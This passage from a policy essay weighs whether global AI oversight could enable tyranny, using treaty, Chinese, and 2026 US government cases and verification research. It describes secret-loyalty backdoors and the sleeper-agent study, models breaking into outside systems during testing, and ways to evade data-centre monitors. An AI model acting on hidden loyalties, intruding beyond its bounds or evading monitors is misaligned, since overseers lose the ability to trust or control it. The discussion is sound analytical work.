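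Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups object to that definition. Each country decides which crimes are punishable by four years or more in prison, and in some countries these include insulting the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. The crime need not involve hacking. The groups also fear that prosecutors could charge security researchers who break into systems to find faults.

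The treaty does contain limits. A government may refuse to help if it believes the request was made to punish someone for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinions, and no one may read the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights. Iran called a vote to delete that last provision and lost by 102 to 23. Yet the main safeguards on surveillance, such as review by a judge, depend on each country's own law, so they will be weakest in the countries where people most need them.

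The convention is too new to have much of a record, so the objections are still predictions, though the FATF's history makes them believable. An AI treaty that required every member to monitor researchers would raise the same problem, because it would oblige governments that already want to watch people to do so.

### China's tests for chatbots

In February 2024, a Chinese government standards committee issued a technical document on how companies should check that their chatbots uphold the "core socialist values" that the country's rules require.

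The document lists 31 risks. The first group covers political content, such as inciting people to subvert the state or undermine national unity. Others cover discrimination, commercial secrets and privacy. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must pass. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A further 500 questions check for excessive caution, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. Some of these questions concern China's political system and leaders, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

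The same document briefly warns providers about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, which are risks that Western safety researchers also worry about. A company that wants its model approved has to satisfy the same officials about both kinds of risk.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and American models and found that the Chinese ones refused questions about Chinese politics far more often. Some of the difference may come from training data that censors had already shaped. China's AI rules exempt research and services that the public cannot use. But if the regulator objects to a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square, the company has no independent court or press to turn to.

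China had censored the internet for decades before it began licensing chatbots, so AI oversight did not make the country authoritarian. Its licensing system is better evidence that a government will use the power to approve AI to control whatever it already wants to control. It also shows that pass marks and question banks, which look neutral, work just as well for censorship as for safety.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

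The US government blocked AI models before any law clearly gave it the power to do so. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. It presumably could not quickly check each user's nationality.

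The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips to other countries. The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so an order about exports could apply to a foreigner using a chatbot in Chicago. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so Anthropic could not easily have challenged the order in court.

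Anthropic thought the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5 might rest on a misunderstanding about security flaws in the model, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute.

The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement in a letter dated 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the withdrawal came 18 days after the order. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Accounts of the reason for the withdrawal differ. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the company had added safeguards,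 but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The order may have been justified. If Fable 5 had a flaw that let users launch serious cyberattacks, 18 days was a reasonable wait for a repair. But officials could act without publishing their evidence or facing a judge, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sound.

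Leicht, in *Locked Down*, sees the episode as part of a ratchet in which officials overreach, companies and commentators protest, and officials retreat partway but keep some of the new control. He thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first, and notes that OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models when told to wait. In his account, power moves towards the executive and its intelligence agencies one crisis at a time without anyone needing to be malicious, because each official reacts to a real danger. This resembles the creeping surveillance that critics fear from a global halt, except that it took months, required no treaty and began with companies instead of private homes.

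### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The other American case began because Anthropic refused to drop two safety limits on Claude, which forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US military had been using a special version of Claude under those terms, but the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or perhaps treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without limits.

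Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

Congress created the power in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. To use it, the secretary must by law consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and explain the risk to congressional committees. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

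The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little these conditions achieved. Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment after Hegseth had announced the result. The record described no milder measure that the department had considered. Michael called Anthropic a hostile company that posed an unacceptable threat, then two days later emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. He had also warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim because the company could not access a model once the military had installed it.

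On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the 2010 law. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such designations go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld this one by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

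The conflict comes partly from wording, since the 2010 law concerns what "an adversary" might do and the 2018 law what "any person" might do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just by being willing to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive. But the two courts also reached opposite conclusions about retaliation after looking at the same events, and wording can't explain that difference.

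Joel Thayer makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a firm that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

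On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

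In this dispute over military purchasing, a government used a security power to try to remove a developer's limit on surveillance. The case only loosely resembles a regulator judging whether a model is safe. But anyone who gives a state the power to approve AI has to consider that the state might approve only models that will do what it wants.

### Where the abused powers differ from the contained ones

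Comparing the cases side by side makes some patterns easier to see:

| Power | What officials examine | Who applies it | Used beyond its stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium and plutonium | International inspectors | Little sign of it |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Weapons sites and records | Inspectors on loan from governments | Yes, reportedly for American spying |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals and factories | International inspectors, national prosecutors | Once by prosecutors, until a court stopped them |
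| FATF standards | Bank accounts and charities | National governments | Yes, in several countries |
| Cybercrime convention | Private communications | National police | Too early to know |
| China's chatbot rules | What models say | National regulator | No, because political control is a stated purpose |
| Export order of June 2026 | Access to two AI models | US Commerce Department | Unclear, since the evidence is secret |
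| Supply-chain designation | A supplier's conduct and terms | US defense secretary | One court says yes, another no |

What officials examine seems to matter a good deal. A list of a newspaper's donors is much more useful against its editor than a record of how much plutonium a reactor holds. It also matters who applies the rule. A finance or interior ministry has domestic enemies and can freeze their accounts the same day, whereas an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency has no police force and leaves after the inspection.

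Loose definitions contributed to most of the abuses. Prosecutors in the Bond case, Turkish officials and Hegseth each relied on a term that could cover far more than its drafters probably intended. Courts sometimes corrected this, but only for people who could get to court. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting it from 149 former judges and from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. A Ugandan charity with frozen accounts may not be able to pay a lawyer.

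These features are hard to separate from the kind of country involved. Denmark and Nicaragua both promised to follow the same FATF standards, but only Nicaragua used them to close down its civil society. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the wording of a global rule hardly matters and that free countries stay free. The American cases cast some doubt on the second conclusion, because a long-established democracy used security powers against one of its own companies twice within four months, and its judges still disagree about whether the first use was lawful.

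The draft treaty on superintelligence contains both kinds of power. Counting chips at declared data centres is similar to counting fuel rods. Interviewing researchers, banning publications and inspecting what customers run on a data centre's computers are more like examining bank accounts, and national agencies would do much of that work under their own laws.

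## Whether power concentrates more without global oversight

The risk of tyranny is a reason to oppose global oversight only if oversight makes tyranny more likely. Without a treaty, companies and governments will keep building more capable AI, which could also leave a few people in control of everyone else.

### How racing could concentrate power

Scher and colleagues think the greater risk of authoritarian rule comes from racing towards superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend, might give whoever controls it unrivalled economic and military power. As things stand, a private company would probably build it with very little public oversight, perhaps with government help. They estimate that one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in the world, and little could stop them from making that control permanent. A halt would prevent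 this and leave time to design better institutions.

The argument assumes that the makers of a superintelligence succeed in controlling it, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely. They think a race would probably end in extinction before anyone could become a dictator. The argument is therefore aimed mainly at people who are more optimistic about alignment, because it matters a great deal who controls an obedient superintelligence. The argument also assumes that one developer gets far ahead of the others. The leading models were only months apart in late 2025, and several developers with similar AI might keep one another in check.

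Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Advanced AI could reduce the group's need for willing soldiers and officials in three ways:

- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- The people running an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then join a coup after the army had deployed them.
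- A few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones.

Davidson and his colleagues think this could happen even in an established democracy. Nobody has staged such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training, which shows that developers can hide a behaviour in a model. Loyalty to a person would be much harder to build in, because the model would have to work out what served that person in situations its developers had not foreseen.

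A halt would do most to prevent coups that depend on future models, and less to stop a government from using existing AI to watch its opponents. Davidson and colleagues also propose remedies that a single country could adopt, such as auditing for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The danger of a coup is therefore a good reason to change how countries develop AI now, but it doesn't by itself require a worldwide halt.

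### Why waiting could lead to harsher control

Supporters of early controls also argue that governments that reject them now may adopt much more intrusive ones later. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they understand what superintelligence would mean for their power. Meanwhile, companies will sell more chips in more places, and better methods will let each chip do more.

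Suppose a dangerous model would take 1,000 chips to train today. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year, as the draft treaty assumes, the model would take about 37 chips after a three-year wait, and inspectors would have to look for clusters of that size from the first day. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as the newer estimate suggests, they would have to look for clusters of about five. A halt that began today would eventually face the same problem, but probably more slowly, because it would also restrict the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

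On a more pessimistic version of this argument, governments will end up monopolising the most capable AI whatever happens. If AI lets a small group build a weapon that could kill millions, and nobody can defend against it, somebody has to stop such groups from getting that AI. That enforcer must be strong enough to overrule every company and country that refuses to cooperate. Power would then concentrate even without a treaty, possibly during an emergency.

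This conclusion depends on several assumptions about attack and defence. It must be impossible, or far too expensive, to defend against at least one cheap weapon. That condition isn't very demanding, because one such weapon is enough. If AI made ten new kinds of weapon possible, and each had an independent 90% chance of having a good defence, the chance that all ten did would be only about 35%. Defences could also arrive too late. Scher and colleagues think people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but that AI will probably be able to attack them before then.

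Controls on everything else an attacker needs must fail too. Someone with a recipe for a new virus still needs genetic material and a laboratory, so governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA instead of regulating AI. The pessimists answer that AI may make weapons from ingredients so common that policing every laboratory would be more intrusive than policing AI. Deterrence must also break down, as it probably would if thousands of groups had such weapons. Suppose each group had a 0.1% chance of using its weapon in a given year. The chance that at least one did so would be about 0.9% with nine groups and 63% with 1,000.

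Restrictions on AI also have to work. If a determined group can train or steal a model, a monopoly concentrates power without providing much protection.

The case against waiting is strongest if the first really dangerous models are close. If the next three years of models are harmless, nobody will need to search for the small clusters that can reproduce them, and governments will know more about what to ban. Nobody can say with confidence how close dangerous models are. Scher and colleagues would set strict limits early because of that uncertainty, while their opponents think it is a reason not to restrict people yet.

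### The case for wide access and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that restrictions on AI would have to become harsher over time, but conclude that governments should not rely on them. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform society, because people and organisations adapt slowly, and they expect people to stay in control.

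They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on publishing models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost is small for a state. They also think restrictions would make society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared for a leak. And if only a few companies had the best models, only their employees could study them closely for dangers.

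Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience instead, which means reducing both the chance that a failure causes harm and the damage if it does. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse would block honest users and barely slow down criminals. Email filters and secure browsers work better, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would also screen orders for materials that could go into a biological weapon, and give software companies powerful AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do.

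This is almost the reverse of the pessimists' view of attack and defence, and it is more convincing for some dangers than others. An email filter that stops 99% of phishing is very useful, but a system that stopped 99% of attempts to release a deadly, contagious virus could still allow a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about biological weapons is already widely available online, so the same defences are needed with or without AI. That is a good reason to build the defences, but they might not be enough if AI greatly increased the number of people capable of an attack.

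Events since 2025 have weakened another part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, and that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. But in the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into outside systems during testing. They caused no catastrophe, but they were able to do harm without first being trusted with important tasks.

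The authors acknowledge that their advice would be risky if they are wrong about superintelligence. Some of the resilience policies they discuss would help in either case, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. Others, such as publishing models openly and spreading authority among many regulators, would help with ordinary AI but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The authors would pursue this second group cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can do that with regulators by merging them later, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

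### How the resilience argument has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their forecast more conditional but kept the policy. Their original essay rejected the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. A few months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and quickly becomes superintelligent. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

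In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will study the prospects of such self-improvement and the slower social changes they expect. They still think human institutions will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of protection against AI risks and want it to become central.

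Their argument now has a stated exception, and people disagree about how close the world is to it. AI already helps to build its successors, but that doesn't show that the discontinuity has happened, because AI could speed up research considerably and still leave human organisations plenty of time to adapt.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that governments which fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective". Supporters of an early treaty also expect neglect to end in harsh controls, but the two sides disagree about how to prevent that. The essay adds that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large. This reluctance is a serious problem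 for the resilience strategy, which needs many agencies to do ordinary policy well for years. If the agencies don't, the strategy's own supporters expect something closer to the regime they oppose.

Private companies already restrict access to AI without any treaty. Konwinski points out in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of them now decide who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed. He describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He proposes a well-funded public research commons that would give independent scientists access to frontier models and computing power.

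Konwinski admits that even a well-resourced commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Such a commons would probably be better at finding faults in their models than at limiting their power. His essay still shows that rejecting global oversight wouldn't keep AI open to everyone, because the cost of frontier models already keeps most people out.

### Whether restraint helps authoritarian states

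A treaty that prevents a dictatorship at home might still help one abroad. Carlsmith thinks democratic countries could lose their lead in AI through restraint, allowing an authoritarian state to gain permanent military and economic dominance. This could happen if democracies regulated their own companies and their rivals did not. Even under a treaty, a halt could give rivals time to catch up, and joint approval of new models could reveal the leader's methods to them. He adds that an agreement could in principle hold every country at its current level. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty.

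Carlsmith suggests several reasons why people worried about AI safety may dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. They may think that no tyranny could be remotely as bad as extinction, or that nobody could control a superintelligence, so it would hardly matter who built it. They may also fear that talking about the danger will make the AI race worse. He doesn't think these reasons justify ignoring the danger.

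Supporters of a halt who argue that a race could make a few company executives into dictators are assuming that somebody can control a superintelligence. If so, it also matters whether the Chinese government gets one first. If nobody can control it, both worries largely disappear and only the danger of extinction remains. It would be inconsistent to make the assumption about American companies but not about China.

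The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The idea has had real influence. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters defended as necessary to stay ahead of China, although it never became law. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

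- Extra speed must produce a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
- Regulation must slow innovation a good deal. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he cites research on environmental rules, which found that they usually did little harm to competitiveness and sometimes encouraged new technology.
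- A lead won without safeguards must make a country safer. Abiri thinks it would instead leave everyone more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually AI that nobody can control.

His point about speed is well supported, but a small gap can also be an argument against restraint, because even a short pause could let a rival that is only a few months behind take the lead. The performance figures come from people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer, so they may miss differences in the abilities that matter most to an army. If AI became able to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might become permanent.

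The evidence about the cost of regulation is also a poor guide to the effects of a halt, because a car company can meet a pollution standard and keep designing better cars, while a halt is meant to stop companies from building better AI. The effect on the American lead depends on the rule. If China is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a disclosure law would use up almost none of that lead. A 90-day waiting period could use up half of it if Chinese developers didn't wait too.

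Abiri and Carlsmith can therefore both be right. Scrapping safety rules may do little to secure a lasting lead, and a one-sided or badly designed halt may still give a lead away. Keeping the lead also would not guarantee that a democracy controlled the result, because if Davidson and his colleagues are right about coups, the country that wins the race could become a dictatorship.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

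People who agree about all the facts could still disagree about global oversight, because they may weigh extinction and permanent tyranny differently. A simple model helps to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes human extinction, *q* the chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survives, and *w* how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. A value of 1 means that they are equally bad, and a value above 1 means that tyranny is worse. The expected loss is

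*L* = *p* + *w*(1 − *p*)*q*

and oversight is better if it makes *L* smaller. The figures below are invented, but each row roughly matches a position in the debate.

| Belief about oversight | Extinction risk without it, then with it | Tyranny risk without it, then with it | Oversight is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents extinction but encourages tyranny | 10%, 5% | 5%, 10% | *w* is below 1 |
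| The same, but AI is much less dangerous | 1%, 0.5% | 5%, 10% | *w* is below 0.1 |
| Racing encourages tyranny even more | 10%, 5% | 15%, 10% | Always |
| Restricting AI weakens society's defences | 1%, 1.5% | 5%, 10% | Never |

Values affect the answer only in the first two rows. Scher and colleagues' view is close to the third row, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is close to the fourth, so they disagree mostly about facts. They differ over whether superintelligence is likely soon, whether defence can keep up with attack and whether restrictions would hold. Evidence could settle some of these questions, for example by showing how much AI speeds up its own development, or whether software companies can fix security flaws as fast as AI finds them.

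The case for oversight also depends on how long it lasts. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, at about 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove all of that risk, another year of delay would be worthwhile for civilisation if it reduced the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. If the oversight body also had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, and this would be as bad as extinction, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.6 points. Early safety research might well do that, but later years would probably bring smaller gains, so a five-year halt could be justified even if a fifty-year halt was not.

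Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this kind of sum. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nobody can soundly put numbers on AI risks, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise theory to calculate from. They compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until they measured its path more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor think research might likewise show that the real risk of misalignment is zero. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. That is sensible where such policies exist, but a government deciding whether to ban a model has to act on some view of the risk, even if it never puts a number on it.

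More evidence wouldn't settle the value of *w*. It could be set low because people under a tyranny are still alive, and a regime that looks permanent may not be. Some people also argue that a ruler with superintelligence could give everyone a very comfortable life at almost no cost, so even a slightly kind ruler would probably do it. But dictators have often harmed people for reasons unrelated to scarcity, and a permanent regime could make its moral mistakes permanent. Someone who expects such a regime to inflict suffering on a huge scale could reasonably think it worse than extinction.

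Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a moral objection that no value of *w* captures. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A ban on superintelligence rests on such beliefs, but so does the decision to build it, because the developer risks other people's lives on its belief that the system will be safe, which many reasonable people reject.

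## How oversight could be kept within limits

A government could accept that frontier AI needs strict oversight and still refuse to create an overseer that nobody can restrain. Carlsmith mentions possible remedies, including several independent oversight bodies, sunset clauses and transparency requirements. Each addresses a different way oversight could become tyranny. Governments have used most of them to limit other powers, with mixed results.

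### Keeping the regulator from building AI

A regulator that owned powerful AI could use it to escape everyone else's control. A law could forbid the regulator from training models, keeping copies of them or holding shares in developers. Its examiners would test each model on the developer's computers, so the regulator could approve or stop models without having a frontier model of its own.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and created a separate safety regulator. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

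But a regulator that never builds a technology may come to depend on the people who do. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. An AI regulator could be even more dependent, because it may need very capable AI just to examine the evidence developers send, and it would have to rent that AI from one of the companies it regulates.

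Separating the regulator from the developer also achieves little if one person commands both. A president who could dismiss the head of the agency and requisition a company's models would have power over both, regardless of the agency's own rules.

### Dividing authority

A treaty could make capture harder by giving different bodies the jobs of setting limits, looking for violations and punishing them, roughly as nuclear oversight does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is particularly cautious about devices that can both monitor and disable chips, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any use of such a device for enforcement.

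Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* connects this idea to the American founders, who divided power so that no institution controlled everything, and to the political economist Elinor Ostrom. She studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water for centuries. The arrangements that lasted tended to have several overlapping ways of catching rule-breakers, so one failure did not ruin the system. The essay mainly argues that professions should govern AI in their own fields, but accepts that states need to coordinate on thresholds for dangerous abilities.

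When several bodies share control, their independence matters more than their number. Suppose three bodies must agree before anyone can switch off a data centre, and each would approve 10% of abusive requests. If they judge independently, all three will approve only 0.1% of those requests. If the same government appoints all three, the figure could be close to 10%. Requiring all three to agree also blocks some justified actions. If each independent body approves 90% of justified requests, all three will approve only about 73%.

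### Letting powers expire

Under a sunset clause, a power ends on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. This is meant to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent by default.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date was more useful for Section 215, one of the other two. In 2013, leaks revealed that the government had used the section to collect the phone records of most Americans. It was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which gave critics leverage, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline helped because lawmakers had learned something new about the power from the leaks.

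The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has no end date. Adding one could help cheats, because a government could secretly prepare a large project and start it the day the ban lapsed. A possible compromise is to keep the limit on training in force while the most intrusive powers, such as compulsory interviews with researchers, expire every two years.

### Courts and published decisions

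Court review protects people from secret or arbitrary decisions, but international bodies are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or appeal to the UN. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU rule that applied the freeze to him, because the EU had given him no chance to defend himself. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and Kadi came off the list in 2012.

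Courts can influence even a global security body, but Kadi waited 11 years and had the money to fight in court. An AI agency would need its own tribunal, with short deadlines and free legal help, or a rule that national courts may refuse to carry out its orders.

Requiring the agency to publish its decisions would help people who never reach a court. If it had to report how often it inspected each country, why, and how many requests it refused, outsiders could notice a suspicious pattern. The agency would have to delay or censor some details, because others could use a full account of how inspectors found a hidden cluster to hide their own. Officials could exploit that exception to conceal abuse, so someone outside the agency should decide what stays secret.

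### Checking a data centre without reading its work

These safeguards restrict how officials use information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way to keep most of it from them. The method would let a rival government check whether a data centre did only the work its operator declared, without reading customers' messages or the company's secrets.

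It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and reconstructing a large file from its hash is practically impossible. The method has five steps:

1. Inspectors make sure that every cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through a gateway device.
2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry a code. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.
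3. The gateway calculates hashes of the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else went out.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers confirm that it produces the same hash and rerun the job to see whether the results match. The inspectors find out whether the check succeeded but never see the data.

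The operator can't substitute innocent data later, because its hash would be different. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records, however large the data centre is. If the operator falsifies only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%.

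The gateway wouldn't directly stop secret training, but it would make the results hard to smuggle out. The biggest remaining risk is that an operator could hide data in the answers that AI models send to customers. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change a model's wording, so the checkers have to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which is a word or part of one. At full capacity, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software of this kind.

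The method also can't find undeclared data centres or decide which work should be legal. Its designers had not built the hardware when they published the paper in June 2026, though they thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### How ready the tools are

In an experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing into an AI chip with a coil outside it. A computer program that had learned to recognize permitted work detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. A dishonest operator could run secret training while inspectors were recording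 the permitted work, and the monitor might then treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

Anthropic and several partners have built FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular answer, without revealing the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify a slowdown. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing the answer. Proving one answer in a thousand would therefore increase the total computing needed by 7 to 9%, which might be practical. But the proofs don't show whether the chips were also used for other work.

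What a treaty allows also affects how soon verification tools could be useful. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking whether chips only run approved models is probably easier than checking whether training stays within a limit. However, a treaty that relied on the easier check would have to ban all training on the monitored chips.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that governments could evade most of the chip-based and device-based methods until research had advanced considerably. David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, wrote in the 2026 forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools still aren't ready. The post says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. AI Frontiers' *An International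 AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, but it relies on simpler methods, in which inspectors work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware. The methods governments could use now are therefore the most intrusive, and a government that wants more private ones may have to wait.

### A dissident research group

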